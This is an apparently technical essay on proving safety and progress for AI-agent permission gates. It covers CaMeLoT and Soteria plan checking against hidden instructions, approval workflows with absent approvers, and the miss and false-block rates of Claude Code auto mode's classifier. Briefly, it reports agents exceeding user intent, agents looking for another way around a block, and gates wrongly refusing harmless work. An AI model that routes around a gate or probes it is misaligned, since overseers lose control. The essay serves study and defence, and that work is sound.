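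Like the proof for Lamport's buffer, this proof needs some assumption that the program keeps running, but strong fairness assumes far more. Van Glabbeek (2019) writes in *Ensuring Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* that a fairness assumption amounts to believing that anyone who tries often enough will eventually succeed. He considers such assumptions unwarranted by default.

One of his examples concerns wireless networks. A protocol should deliver a packet if a chain of working links connects the sender to the receiver and no link breaks before delivery. In a model where links can appear and disappear at any time, a strong enough fairness assumption proves that the packet arrives even without those two conditions. The result has little bearing on real networks, where a receiver may be permanently out of range.

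People sometimes defend fairness by arguing that if every request has the same positive chance of an answer, an answer eventually comes with probability one. Van Glabbeek replies that the chance may shrink with each attempt, and that modellers often include an event without knowing whether it can happen at all. Suppose the approver answers the first request with probability 1/4, the second with 1/9, the third with 1/16 and so on. The probability that no request is ever answered is then 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which equals one half. In an unattended run the chance of an answer is zero from the start, so "the approver eventually answers" is false.

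Van Glabbeek proposes a weaker assumption, that the system does not stop forever while a non-blocking transition is available. A non-blocking transition is one the system can take by itself, while a *blocking* transition needs outside cooperation that may never come. The assistant's requests and the timeouts are non-blocking, and the approver's answer is blocking. Under this assumption the loop remains a valid counterexample, even with the approver still in the model. This works for requirements about every run, but for a nonblocking check the modeller still has to delete the approver's transition.

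This assumption is slightly too weak when several programs run side by side, because it holds as long as any one of them keeps acting. The assistant could freeze while a backup program carries on. Van Glabbeek and Höfner recommend *justness*, which in effect requires that no component stays idle forever if it can act without outside cooperation. They found that ordinary implementations almost always satisfy it.

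### A deadline followed by a fallback

A designer can avoid depending on the approver by replacing "eventually" with a deadline. Suppose the assistant may request approval three times. After the third timeout, it escalates the ticket to the incident response team and stops. The model must now record how many requests the assistant has made, which increases the number of states from five to ten.

The longest run after opening a ticket has seven steps: three requests, two timeouts, an approval on the third request, and the final step that isolates the machine and resolves the ticket. If no approval comes, the assistant escalates after six steps. The checker can therefore prove that the assistant resolves or escalates every ticket within seven steps. This bound, like other deadlines, is a safety property. If each request times out after ten minutes, the assistant escalates an unanswered ticket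 after about half an hour, plus the time its own steps take.

The proof still assumes that the timer works and that the assistant takes its own steps. The language model may fail to propose the escalation, so the surrounding software should trigger it, as a supervisor with forcible events would.

The fallback also has to work without a person. Here it does so only formally, because the escalation call succeeds whether or not anybody on the team reads it. The ticket rule therefore holds even while the compromised machine stays on the network. *CaMeLoT* also requires approval for blocking an internet address or disabling an account. If nobody is available to give approval, the assistant is not permitted to take any of these containment measures. As with the file-cleaning agent's fallback, the proof should count resolved and escalated tickets separately.

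### What CaMeLoT checks before the assistant acts

CaMeLoT extends CaMeL, a defence developed at Google DeepMind against instructions hidden in the data an agent reads. In CaMeL, one language model writes a plan as a program in restricted Python. A second model, which has no tools, extracts facts from untrusted data. CaMeL checks each tool call when the program reaches it, but CaMeLoT checks the whole program before any tool runs.

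The software turns the program into a finite state machine. It labels each state with the tool being called, where its arguments came from and which tools the program called earlier. The model checker nuXmv then tests the machine against rules written in CTL.

If a plan fails a rule check, CaMeLoT turns the counterexample into plain-language feedback that identifies the rule, the path and where in the program the problem probably lies. The language model then writes a new plan, and the process repeats until a plan passes or the repair budget runs out. The paper reports no success rate for repairs and describes no fallback if the budget runs out. No tool has run by then, so the assistant leaves no work half-finished, but the alert is still unhandled.

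The check covers less than the policies suggest. The approval formula requires only that the plan has requested approval before isolating a machine, not that anyone granted it. The paper's example of a safe plan requests approval on one line and isolates the machine on the next, without checking the answer. The request tool might wait for an answer, but CaMeLoT treats tools as black boxes, and its model moves on after every call. If the tool waits for an approver who never responds, the real run hangs, while in the model the plan goes on to isolate the machine and resolve the ticket. CaMeLoT can therefore detect a plan that has no step to resolve the ticket, but it can't detect that a run will hang waiting for approval.

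Another rule requires isolation on every path. A plan that isolated the machine only if the approver said yes would fail this rule, because the checker ignores the conditions on branches and treats both outcomes as possible. A plan that isolated the machine regardless of the approver's answer would pass both rules.

Loops cause false alarms in a similar way. In the model, a loop may continue or exit after each pass, so the model includes a run that never leaves the loop. Any requirement that something eventually happens after the loop then fails, unless the checker assumes that the loop ends. The paper mentions no such assumption, but it would be reasonable here because the restricted Python excludes arbitrary "while" loops, and a loop over a finite list ends.

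Ignoring conditions has the opposite effect on rules that require something to remain *possible*. From a banking request, CaMeLoT extracted the rule that the agent must still be able to change the password after it checks recent transactions. If a plan changed the password only under a condition that could never hold, the model would still contain that path, so the rule would pass even though the plan could never change the password.

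CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe variants of a hand-written security plan, one for each rule, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. It also caught all the bad plans in four tests where a language model wrote the plan from a misleading request. In 20 more controlled cases, it accepted every correct plan and rejected every violating one, using formulas it had extracted from the request or policy.

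The most useful evidence about progress comes from 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks. CaMeLoT completed 51 and CaMeL alone completed 49. Both blocked the same 17 tasks, and another 22 failed under both because the plan did not do what the user wanted. The experiment ran without replanning after policy violations, so it does not show how many of the blocked tasks replanning would have rescued.

### Soteria's plans always reach an end

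*Soteria* proves more about progress. Its plans are graphs whose edges are tool calls, with conditions that determine which call comes next. A plan ends either in an accepting state, where the task is complete, or in a halting state, where the agent cannot safely continue. An automated verifier tracks what must be true of the plan's data at each state and tests two things:

- Some data can lead to each state before the end. If none can, the plan contains a dead branch, which CaMeLoT's model would miss.
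- Whatever the data, at least one of the conditions for leaving the state holds. A plan with one branch for bookings under 24 hours old and another for those over 24 hours old would fail, because neither covers a booking exactly 24 hours old.

Soteria also rejects every plan that contains a loop. A run that follows a verified plan therefore ends within a fixed number of steps, without getting stuck. This guarantees completion without a fairness assumption, provided that tools return and behave as described and that halting counts as an acceptable end. The last condition is needed because a plan that halts immediately also passes the progress check.

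The proof covers the plan, but the language model may depart from the plan when carrying it out. In the guided mode, the model may make any tool call that violates no rule. In the strict mode, Soteria blocks every call outside the plan, but the model can keep proposing such calls. If a network failure interrupts a permitted call, the model stays in the same state and tries again. The plan includes none of these repetitions, so the proof does not rule out that they continue forever. The experiments stopped each run after 100 steps.

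On 207 tasks with four language models, Soteria had no violations, as expected, since the same rules define a violation and control the gate. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88.0 percent of airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56.0 percent with the best of four alternatives. On retail tasks, the same model without a gate handed 23 of 114 cases to a human, often after it had gathered all the necessary information. With Soteria, the model had a plan that specified which change to make and when. This would be especially useful in an unattended run, where no one is there to take over.

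Other results were less favourable to Soteria. On a set of long file and document tasks, the model completed 18.6 percent with Soteria and 30.2 percent without a gate, although only 11.6 percent of the ungated runs completed the task without a violation. In five repetitions of the airline test with a smaller model and fewer planning attempts, Soteria averaged 50.8 percent and the rule monitor AgentSpec averaged 48.0 percent, with overlapping confidence intervals.

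### State explosion

As with the release agent's net, the number of states multiplies with each independent part, which is known as the state explosion problem. If the assistant in the five-state illustration handled twenty incidents at once, the model would have 5²⁰ states, or about 95 trillion. The automaton multiplies the total again, and its size can grow exponentially with the length of the formula.

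A symbolic checker such as nuXmv reduces the work by representing whole sets of states as formulas. CaMeLoT also leaves out data values, which has the drawback already described. Soteria verifies common procedures separately as sub-plans and relies only on their stated inputs and outcomes. With sub-plans, 65 of 68 planning rounds in one comparison produced a verified plan, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

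Proof by induction avoids listing states. The prover shows that a property holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves it. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, used this method for a gate that controls shell commands. Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the system, infers its effects and keeps them only if the policy allows them. They proved in Lean that seven invariants of a 24-rule policy hold for runs of any length. One is that secret data never enters the agent's context. Another is that once the agent has seen sensitive or untrusted data, the gate refuses every attempt to gain administrator privileges.

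All seven are safety properties, and Sistla and colleagues state that Tether cannot enforce liveness properties. Its rules can also remove permissions permanently, because the label that records how sensitive or untrusted the agent's context has become can rise but never fall. After reading one untrusted web page, an agent can no longer gain privileges that a later step may need. When Sistla and colleagues replayed 1,590 harmless runs, the gate wrongly blocked 74. In 17 of these, a command such as a broad file search had opened sensitive files, so the gate blocked later actions.

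Induction can also prove progress, but the proof needs a quantity that decreases as the run proceeds and cannot decrease forever. In the deadline example, that quantity is the number of approval requests remaining. Tether's invariants include no such quantity.

Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, instead keeps the model small enough to check every state. The model, of an agent that plans and calls tools, has 273 reachable states, and five invariants hold in all of them. For example, the agent cannot call a tool without an authorization token or exceed its budget. Soni also built five deliberately broken models, and the checker rejected each one, which shows that it does not pass every model.

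One of the invariants is that the agent honours its obligations instead of dropping them when they conflict. Checking an invariant can show that the agent never reaches a state where it has lost an obligation, but not that it eventually fulfils one, which is a liveness property. Soni describes no check of liveness or fairness. With only 273 states, a nonblocking check would be quick, and it could show whether the agent can exhaust its budget while an obligation is still outstanding.

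The wider system may tighten its own policy automatically, but only a person may loosen it. Soni concludes that "an unattended system can only converge toward caution". This protects safety, but each tightening may remove a transition that some task needs, and nobody is present to restore it. The system tests proposed changes on recorded data, including for false alarms, but these tests do not show that the agent can still finish every task.

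### A language model that may propose anything

Language models are too large and unpredictable to include in a checkable model, so verifiers usually replace them with a component that may propose any action at any time. *Containment Verification* (2026) does this for PocketFlow, a small framework that connects language models to tools. Its proof represents the language model as a procedure with no body, which may return any action of the permitted types. Moon and Varshney proved that PocketFlow reads files only inside its workspace, calls only listed tools and takes no more than a set number of steps. The proof holds for a more capable model or a hostile one, as long as every outside effect passes through the framework.

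The same generality means that a component may propose only forbidden actions, or idle forever, so nothing guarantees that work gets done. "Every run completes the task" is therefore false under any gate that can only refuse actions, however sensible its rules, and we learn nothing about the policy set by checking it. Moon and Varshney's safety theorem, like the earlier ones, would hold even for a framework that rejected every action. The step limit ensures that a run stops, but the task may still be incomplete.

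A developer can still check whether the policy set is nonblocking, which requires only that *some* sequence of proposals finishes the task. The check would expose a dead end like the full disk in the file-cleaning example. But the real model may never find a sequence that works. The developer could rule this out in the proof by assuming that the model eventually tries every available action, but that assumption is as doubtful as the one about the approver, because a language model can repeat the same mistake indefinitely. CaMeLoT and Soteria fix the plan first, so they can check every run of it. This gives a more informative result, which applies to the agent for as long as it follows the plan.

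## An approval workflow with its approvers absent

Long before AI agents, security researchers asked whether access rules could make a business process impossible to finish. Employees carry out the steps in these processes, and the gate is an access-control system that determines which employee may do which step.

A payment must be prepared and then approved. Ana or Ben may prepare it, Ben or Cy may approve it, and nobody may do both. While Cy is away, Ben is the only available approver, so if the gate lets him prepare the payment, nobody can approve it. Ben's request to prepare it breaks no rule, so a gate that checks only the rules would allow it. A gate that also checks whether the payment can still be approved would refuse Ben's request and let Ana prepare the payment, so that Ben can approve it.

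*Separation of duty* is the rule that a different person must carry out each of two steps. It is meant to prevent one person from committing fraud alone.

### Whether anyone can finish the work

*Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems* (Wang and Li, 2007) describes a workflow by its steps, the order they must follow, the people who may do each one, and constraints between the people who do different steps. A plan assigns one person to every step and is valid if it breaks none of these rules. The *workflow satisfiability problem* asks whether a valid plan exists. The payment has three valid plans when everyone is at work and only one when Cy is away.

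A workflow can have constraints other than separation of duty. In Wang and Li's main example, a university submits a grant proposal in five steps. Four different people must do the first four steps, the clerk who prepares the budget must work in the same department as the researcher, and the reviewers must have no conflict of interest with the researcher.

Wang and Li proved that the problem is NP-complete. Checking a given plan is easy, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. The problem is NP-complete even if separation of duty is the only kind of constraint, because it then includes graph colouring. Each step is a point, each employee is a colour, and a line joins two points if different people must do those steps. A valid plan is a colouring in which joined points have different colours.

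In practice, workflows have few steps, which makes the problem much easier. In a workflow with *k* steps and only separation-of-duty constraints, the planner can leave any step that at least *k* people may do until last, because the other steps use up at most *k* − 1 of those people. The search only has to cover steps with fewer than *k* candidates, and there are at most *k*ᵏ ways to fill them. For five steps, that is at most 3,125 combinations, however many people the organisation employs.

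An algorithm can still confine the exponential growth to the number of steps when some constraints require the same person for two steps. But Wang and Li give strong evidence that no algorithm can do this when constraints use relations that an organisation defines for itself, such as "in the same department".

A gate has to answer requests one at a time. It can tentatively grant each request and check whether a valid plan for the remaining steps still exists. In *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems*, dos Santos and Ranise (2017) point out that this means solving a new satisfiability problem for every request, which is very inefficient. Some of the systems they review therefore compute the gate's decisions before the run.

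### Absences before and during a run

A workflow is *resilient* to *t* absences if it can finish no matter which *t* people are missing. Wang and Li define three versions, which differ in when people may leave and whether they return. The table applies each version to the payment, with *t* = 1 and everyone at work at the start.

| Version | Who may be missing | Can the payment survive one absence? | Complexity of checking |
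|---|---|---|---|
| Static | up to *t* people, from the start | yes | NP-hard, in coNPᴺᴾ |
| Decremental | up to *t* people in total, who may leave at any point and do not return | yes, if Ana prepares it whenever possible | PSPACE-complete |
| Dynamic | up to *t* people at any one step, who may return while others leave | no | PSPACE-complete |

In the decremental version, once Ana has prepared the payment, someone will always be able to approve it, because both Ben and Cy can approve and only one of them can leave. If Ben prepares it and Cy then leaves, no one can approve it. A gate that guarantees decremental resiliency must therefore block Ben from preparing the payment while Ana is available, even if Cy is at work.

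The dynamic version fails when Ana is out on the first day and Cy on the second. Ben has to prepare the payment, and then nobody can approve it, although only one person is missing each day. Under the definition, the planner cannot wait for Cy to return.

Static and decremental resiliency also differ. For example, a firm might have two offices, each with one preparer and one approver, and require both steps to take place in the same office. If one person is missing from the start, the other office can make the payment. But if an approver leaves after a colleague in the same office has prepared the payment, the other office cannot approve it.

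Wang and Li describe these checks as games in which an opponent removes people and a planner assigns steps to those who remain. The static game has a single round, so the check passes if a valid plan exists for every possible set of absences. Problems of this "for every, there exists" form belong to the class coNPᴺᴾ, and Fong (2018) proved in *Results in Workflow Resiliency* that static resiliency is among the hardest problems in that class. In the other two games, the opponent moves before every step. Checking them is PSPACE-complete, which means no problem in PSPACE is harder.

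Zavatteri and Viganò (2019), in *Last man standing*, compute a controller, if one exists, for each of the three games. The controller's strategy is a plan that adapts to absences as they occur. If no controller exists, they call the workflow "breakable". The method resembles the one used to synthesize the release agent's supervisor, with absences as the uncontrollable events.

All three versions assume that anyone present completes the step they receive. An approver who is present but never answers violates this assumption, which is similar to the fairness assumptions about the security assistant's approver.

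### Enforcement that keeps every branch open

In *Obstruction-Free Authorization Enforcement*, Basin, Burri and Karjoth (2011) call a workflow run *obstructed* if the workflow offers some task next but the policy permits nobody to do it. They require runs to be free of obstruction, which is stricter than requiring that the workflow can finish.

The smallest example from Basin and colleagues has a first task followed by a choice between two others, which can be called "accept" and "reject". Employee A may do all three tasks, and employee B may do only the first. Different people must do the first task and "accept". If A does the first task, nobody may do "accept", so the run is obstructed even though it can still finish through "reject". They avoid this by refusing to let A do the first task and leaving it to B.

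They call a gate that does this an *enforcement process*, and it must satisfy two conditions:

- Every run that it permits obeys the authorization policy.
- If one ignores who does each task, the workflow behaves exactly as it would without the gate. The same sequences of tasks are possible, and the gate never removes a task that the workflow would have offered.

In a longer example, a bank evaluates a borrower's collateral. Alice calculates its market value, Claire checks the calculation, and Dave does the next two tasks. Only Alice or Dave may do the final task, but it must go to someone who did none of the earlier ones, so the evaluation is stuck. An enforcement process can prevent this by giving Dave's two tasks to Bob, which leaves Dave eligible for the final one.

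The gate refuses some people whom the policy would allow, so the organisation has less freedom in assigning work. The gate may also be hard to compute. Deciding whether an enforcement process exists is NP-hard, and the straightforward exact method takes time that is double exponential in the number of users and constraints.

Basin and colleagues therefore offer an approximation based on graph colouring, which assigns one fixed person to each task. It may miss an existing enforcement process, but any process it finds is correct. Basin, Burri and Karjoth (2012), in an extended report with the same title, measured about 200 milliseconds for the bank example, half for network communication. Solving time rose only slightly in tests with up to 50 users.

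A simpler test, for workflows with only separation-of-duty constraints, takes polynomial time. If no task conflicts with more than k others and every task has more than k authorized people, an enforcement process exists. Each step of the payment conflicts with one other step and has two authorized people, so the payment passes. Without Cy, only Ben may approve, so the test is inconclusive, although a gate that reserves Ben for the approval would work.

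Looking ahead does not help if the right choice depends on a decision nobody has made yet. In one of the 2012 examples, Alice or Bob may do the first task, but only Alice may do the second. A choice made after the first task and before the second determines whether the same person or different people must do them. Alice should do the first task if the same person must do both, and Bob should do it if different people must, so no enforcement process exists.

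The method also assumes a fixed set of users. If the set includes Cy, an enforcement process may let Ben prepare the payment, which will then be stuck if Cy goes home. The modeller has to remove absent people before computing the gate, and the guarantee no longer holds if someone else leaves during the run.

### Every approver missing

Neither Wang and Li nor Basin and colleagues analyse a run with nobody present, but their definitions can be applied to one. If only *m* people may do a step, no version of resiliency can hold for *m* or more absences, because all *m* may be missing. In an unattended run everyone is missing, so no step that requires a person can be carried out, and neither can any step that must come after it.

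An unattended run is easier to check than resiliency in general, because the modeller knows exactly who is missing and doesn't have to consider every possible set of absences. The modeller can remove all the people and solve the ordinary satisfiability problem for the remaining software. With a single agent, this means assigning it every step and checking whether the rules allow that. If the agent prepares payments and a person must approve them, the check fails immediately.

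In Wang and Li's model, a valid plan must include every step, so the model cannot represent a workflow that ends early. The workflow needs a branch to an end state that the agent can reach without a person. For example, if a payment is not approved by a deadline, the software could cancel the draft and record that nobody was paid.

Adding this branch makes the workflow nonblocking but does not remove the obstruction. The workflow still offers an approval step that nobody can perform, so the run is obstructed under Basin and colleagues' definition, even though expiry would end it. The modeller can either delete the approval step from the unattended version or require only that the workflow be nonblocking. If the payment's details are already known, someone could instead approve it before the run. That was not possible for the release agent's patch, which had not yet been written.

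Some designs for agent systems specify what happens when an approval request times out. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lets the organisation choose whether a timeout terminates the action or holds it. A held action stays on hold indefinitely if the approver never returns. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) gives each request a deadline, after which a safe default defined by the policy applies. A progress proof would have to include that default and show that it leads to an acceptable end without human input.

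*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) lets an agent do other tasks while a request is pending. The agent can keep doing useful work, but only until all its remaining tasks depend on the missing approval.

### Approvals that arrive late

If an approver is away for only a few hours, the facts behind a request may change before the answer arrives. Peng and Wu (2026) call this a stale approval in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*. In their example, a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits for the day, and a transfer of 1 credit is waiting for review. Meanwhile, another transfer of 1 credit goes through, so carrying out the first transfer when its approval arrives would bring the total to 11.

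The gate can check the budget again when the approval arrives, but it may then refuse a transfer that a person has just approved. Alternatively, it can reserve the credit while the request is pending. The approval then stays valid, but no other transfer can use that credit. If the approver never answers, a reservation without an expiry date could block other agents' payments, including those that need no approval.

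*Faramesh* (2026) takes the first approach. A human approval only updates the recorded state, and the gate then evaluates the action again. The gate may therefore still block an approved action once the budget is spent.

An approved action also has to be carried out. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested whether rejected actions were always blocked and whether approved actions finished within a set limit. CrewAI, a framework for running agents, blocked all 672 rejected actions but left 336 of 672 approved actions undone. It recorded each approval but did not always resume the approved step after a pause. After Deng and colleagues repaired the scheduling code, all 672 approved actions finished.

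These runs show that a system can enforce every rejection and still lose approved work. A resiliency proof would miss this fault because it assumes that an assigned step gets done. The failure rate of one half does not measure how often deployed agents fail, because the runs repeated 42 proposals under different conditions.

Deng and colleagues also found stale approvals in another framework, Agno. In their test, a bank transfer was approved on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then reduced the balance so much that the transfer would break this condition. Agno still made the transfer in all four such runs with each of three language models.

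### Delegation, emergency override and relaxed constraints

dos Santos and Ranise describe a conflict between compliance, which means following the policy, and continuity, which means keeping the business running. When a workflow is stuck, an administrator can grant someone an extra permission, which breaks the original policy, or cancel the work. They consider it best to prevent the workflow from reaching that point.

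An organisation can authorize more people in advance. If Ana could also approve payments, Ana and Ben could do the two steps in either order while Cy was away. But this would weaken security, because Ana would hold the approval permission even on days when Cy is at work. Basin, Burri and Karjoth examine this balance between protection and empowerment in *Optimal Workflow-aware Authorizations*.

*Delegation* lets a person share or transfer permissions. Suppose Ben has prepared the payment and Cy, before leaving, delegates the approval to Ana. Different people still prepare and approve the payment, but the original policy did not allow Ana to approve payments. Dos Santos and Ranise describe algorithms by Crampton and Khambhammettu that grant a delegation only if the workflow remains satisfiable. They also describe automatic delegation, which responds when authorized users are absent. *Enhancing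 Workflow Systems Resiliency by Using Delegation and Priority Concepts* (El Bakkali, 2013) combines delegation with priorities to finish workflows that lack authorized users.

An *emergency override* grants a permission that the policy withholds. The extra permission from an administrator is one form, and it removes the protection of the rule it overrides. Someone must also decide that there is an emergency, so an unattended run can't use an override unless software makes that decision. An override that took effect whenever no approver answered would remove the approval requirement from the runs that nobody is watching. An attacker could then get a payment through by keeping the approver from seeing the request.

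Another approach is to allow some violations but minimise their penalties. *The Bi-Objective Workflow Satisfiability Problem and Workflow Resiliency* (2015) uses two penalties, one for breaking constraints between steps and one for assigning people to steps they are not authorised to do. If Ben has prepared the payment and Cy is away, letting Ben approve it breaks separation of duty, while letting Ana approve it breaks the authorisation rule. The organisation has to set the penalties according to how serious each violation is, and a low penalty for self-approval would defeat the purpose of requiring two people.

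dos Santos and Ranise also describe a method by Holderer and colleagues for completing a run that is already stuck. It looks for the most similar successful run in past records. Without such records, it uses a Petri net to find a route to the end that may break some of the net's rules. Such a route restores progress, but a safety proof that depends on those rules no longer covers the run.

In an unattended run, permissions can be delegated only to software. An organisation might let a second agent approve the first agent's payments. The two agents count as different users, so the workflow becomes satisfiable and formally keeps separation of duty. But if both run the same language model, both may accept the same misleading invoice. Wang and Li raise a similar problem with close relatives, who are different people but more likely to collude, and they let a policy exclude pairs with a conflict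 of interest. If a policy treated two copies of one model as such a pair, the approval step would again be impossible unless the organisation had an independent checker that it trusted to approve payments.

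## A coding agent with no user present: repeated refusals and forced termination

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can already have a language model approve its actions in place of the user. The agent runs on the model Claude and edits files and runs shell commands on a developer's machine. Originally it asked the user before most of these actions. Users accepted 93 percent of the requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and some switched the checks off. On 24 March 2026, Anthropic announced an alternative in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions instead of the user.

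### How the classifier decides

Claude can read and search files without review. Most edits inside the project also skip review, because the user can inspect them later through version control. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. The agent's explanations therefore can't affect the classifier's decision, and an instruction hidden in a file can't reach the classifier directly.

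The review has two stages. The first is fast, answers only yes or no, and leans towards blocking. If it blocks a call, the second stage reasons through the same material and makes the final decision. Anthropic measured the errors of both:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
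| 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted | dangerous calls allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | dangerous calls allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the wrong blocks but increases the number of dangerous calls that get through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent.

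These rates describe the launch version, and Anthropic has since changed both the rules and the default model. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers stopped 13.6 percent of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89 percent. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Even so, a proof that relies on a human approver may assume more careful review than people actually give.

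### What happens after repeated refusals

When the classifier blocks a call, Claude receives the refusal as the result of that call and can try something else. In the original design, the refusal came with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. Anthropic calls this "deny-and-continue".

If a user is present, auto mode pauses after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total, and Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. A developer can also start Claude Code from a script, as a non-interactive run that has no way to ask for approval. In the original design, Claude Code terminated such a run when it reached either limit.

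According to Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation as of November 2026, users cannot change either refusal limit. The count of total refusals runs for the whole session and resets only after it has itself triggered a pause. If a non-interactive run reaches either limit and the developer has not supplied a tool to answer permission requests, Claude Code refuses the action, but Claude keeps working and the run is not terminated.

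In many sessions, Anthropic's server now reviews the agent's actions, and Claude Code refuses any action for which the server returns no verdict. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, Claude Code can stop the agent's turn, which is the one forced stop that remains.

An unattended session may be an interactive one that the user has left. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and produced three proposed code changes. If a session like this reaches a limit at midnight in an ordinary terminal, Claude Code prompts for approval while the user is asleep, and the work presumably waits until morning. Approving the action then resumes auto mode. According to Anthropic's guide to configuring auto mode, the user can also select an action to retry from a list of blocked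 actions. Claude Code then notifies Claude that it may try again and resumes the conversation. Both methods let an interrupted session continue later, but they need a person.

Claude Code puts a deadline on one kind of question. If Claude tries to delete a critical directory, such as the user's home directory, the terminal shows an approval question with a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, Claude Code refuses the deletion and tells Claude what to do instead. After three unanswered questions, it refuses such deletions without asking. The security assistant's deadline worked similarly, but its fallback closed the ticket, while this one only lets the agent continue.

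### Consent that nobody is there to give

Users can override many of the classifier's rules by naming the exact action they want. For example, Claude is authorised to overwrite the history of a shared branch if the user explicitly asks it to force-push that branch, but not if the user only asks it to "clean up the repo". In an unattended run, the user can't give this permission after the start, so such a rule blocks the action for the whole run unless the opening request or the settings already cover it.

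Users can also add restrictions in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying". The classifier enforces the restriction until the user lifts it, and Anthropic specifies that Claude cannot lift it by judging that the condition has been met. With no user to lift the restriction, Claude cannot deploy at all, so a progress proof cannot count deployment as a permitted action. Safety is less certain because Claude Code does not store the restriction as a rule. The classifier rereads it from the conversation each time, so the restriction may disappear if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops that message. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for a hard guarantee.

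Wrong blocks also matter more in longer runs. At a rate of 0.4 percent, 5,000 harmless calls would produce 20 wrong blocks on average. Under the original design, that was enough to terminate a non-interactive run, even if Claude had recovered from every one. Wrong blocks are also not independent of each other. Anthropic's documentation says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. If it does not know that a server belongs to the company, it may block every call to that server. Three wrong blocks in a row are therefore more likely than if the errors were independent, when the chance would be about one in 16 million for any given three calls.

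### Why a more permissive gate can cause more refusals

In most supervisory control theory, a refused event doesn't happen. When an action is refused, a language-model agent receives an error and proposes something else, and every proposal requires a call to the model. Gu and Zhu include these retries in their analysis. They assume that in each state, the agent proposes each action with a fixed probability. If the gate refuses the action, the state stays the same and the agent draws again from the same probabilities.

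Gu and Zhu's first example has a start, a room and a goal. At the start, the agent proposes to enter the room with probability *a* and to go directly to the goal with probability 1 − *a*. In the room, it proposes a forbidden action with probability *b* and leaves for the goal with probability 1 − *b*. For a coding agent, the room could be a production server that it may log in to but must not change. They suggest that *b* might be close to 1 if an injected instruction keeps requesting the forbidden action.

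Two gates are both safe and nonblocking. The maximally permissive supervisor lets the agent enter the room, because the room itself is harmless, and refuses only the forbidden action. A stricter gate refuses entry. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.99, the expected number of model calls works out as follows:

1. Let *R* be the expected number of calls from the room. The agent always makes one call, and with probability *b* the gate refuses it and the agent is back where it was. So *R* = 1 + *bR*, which gives *R* = 1/(1 − *b*) = 100.
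2. Under the permissive gate, the first call always succeeds, and with probability *a* it leads to the room. The expected total is 1 + *aR* = 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 51.
3. Under the stricter gate, let *S* be the expected number of calls from the start. With probability *a* the gate refuses and the agent tries again, so *S* = 1 + *aS*, which gives *S* = 1/(1 − *a*) = 2.

On average, 49.5 of the 51 calls are refusals, compared with one of the two calls under the stricter gate. The stricter gate needs fewer calls whenever *b* is greater than *a*, and the ratio between the two gates' call counts grows without limit as *b* approaches 1.

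Gu and Zhu also consider a fixed budget of calls per run. A limit on consecutive refusals, like Claude Code's original one, needs only a small change to their calculation. The figures that follow are not from their paper. Suppose that three refusals in a row end the run. Under the permissive gate, this happens if the agent enters the room and then proposes the forbidden action three times, which has probability *ab*³ = 0.5 × 0.970, or about 48.5 percent. Under the stricter gate, it happens if the agent proposes to enter three times, which has probability *a*³, or 12.5 percent. Raising the limit helps the stricter gate far more than the permissive one:

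| Refusals in a row that end the run | Runs ended, permissive gate | Runs ended, stricter gate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48.5% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 45.2% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 40.9% | 0.0001% |

With a limit of three, the permissive gate averages about 2.5 calls and the stricter one 1.75. The limit removes most of the difference in the number of calls, but it causes some tasks to be lost.

It also produces a refusal cascade, a series of refusals in which each one makes further refusals or the loss of the task more likely. Under the stricter gate, the chance of losing the run is 12.5 percent at the start, 25 percent after one refusal and 50 percent after two. Under the permissive gate, the decisive step is entering the room. After that, the agent has a 97 percent chance of losing the run, even though the gate has not yet refused anything.

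If Claude Code's current rule for non-interactive runs applied to this example, every run would eventually finish, though runs with the permissive gate would take 51 calls on average. This assumes the agent's probabilities stay fixed. Gu and Zhu acknowledge that a real agent may change its proposals after a refusal, repeat the same call every time, or give up. A blocked agent may also look for another way to get the same result.

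Gu and Zhu compute the gate that hinders the agent least, given an estimate of the agent's probabilities. The method starts from the maximally permissive supervisor and also refuses any action that would lead to more later calls than refusing it now would. It only removes permissions, so the gate stays safe even if the estimate is wrong. One version of their release agent sometimes asks to deploy too early, but only after running the tests. The computed gate makes this agent run the security scan before the tests exactly when the probability of such a request exceeds 43/60, or about 72 percent.

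The method assumes the agent does not know which actions the gate would permit. Telling the agent would change its proposals. It would also let an attacker who controls the agent learn immediately what they could otherwise learn only one refusal at a time.

### How often agents recovered after a block

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured what real language models did after a refusal. Their paper is the source of the figures on blocked actions that Dantas and colleagues cite. Sah and colleagues tested two open models, GPT-OSS-20B with 20 billion parameters and GLM-4-9B with 9 billion, on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Each model ran in three designs:

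- an agent with no verifier
- an agent with a planning step and a verifier that checks proposals for general correctness
- the same agent with a verifier that also has the company's written policy

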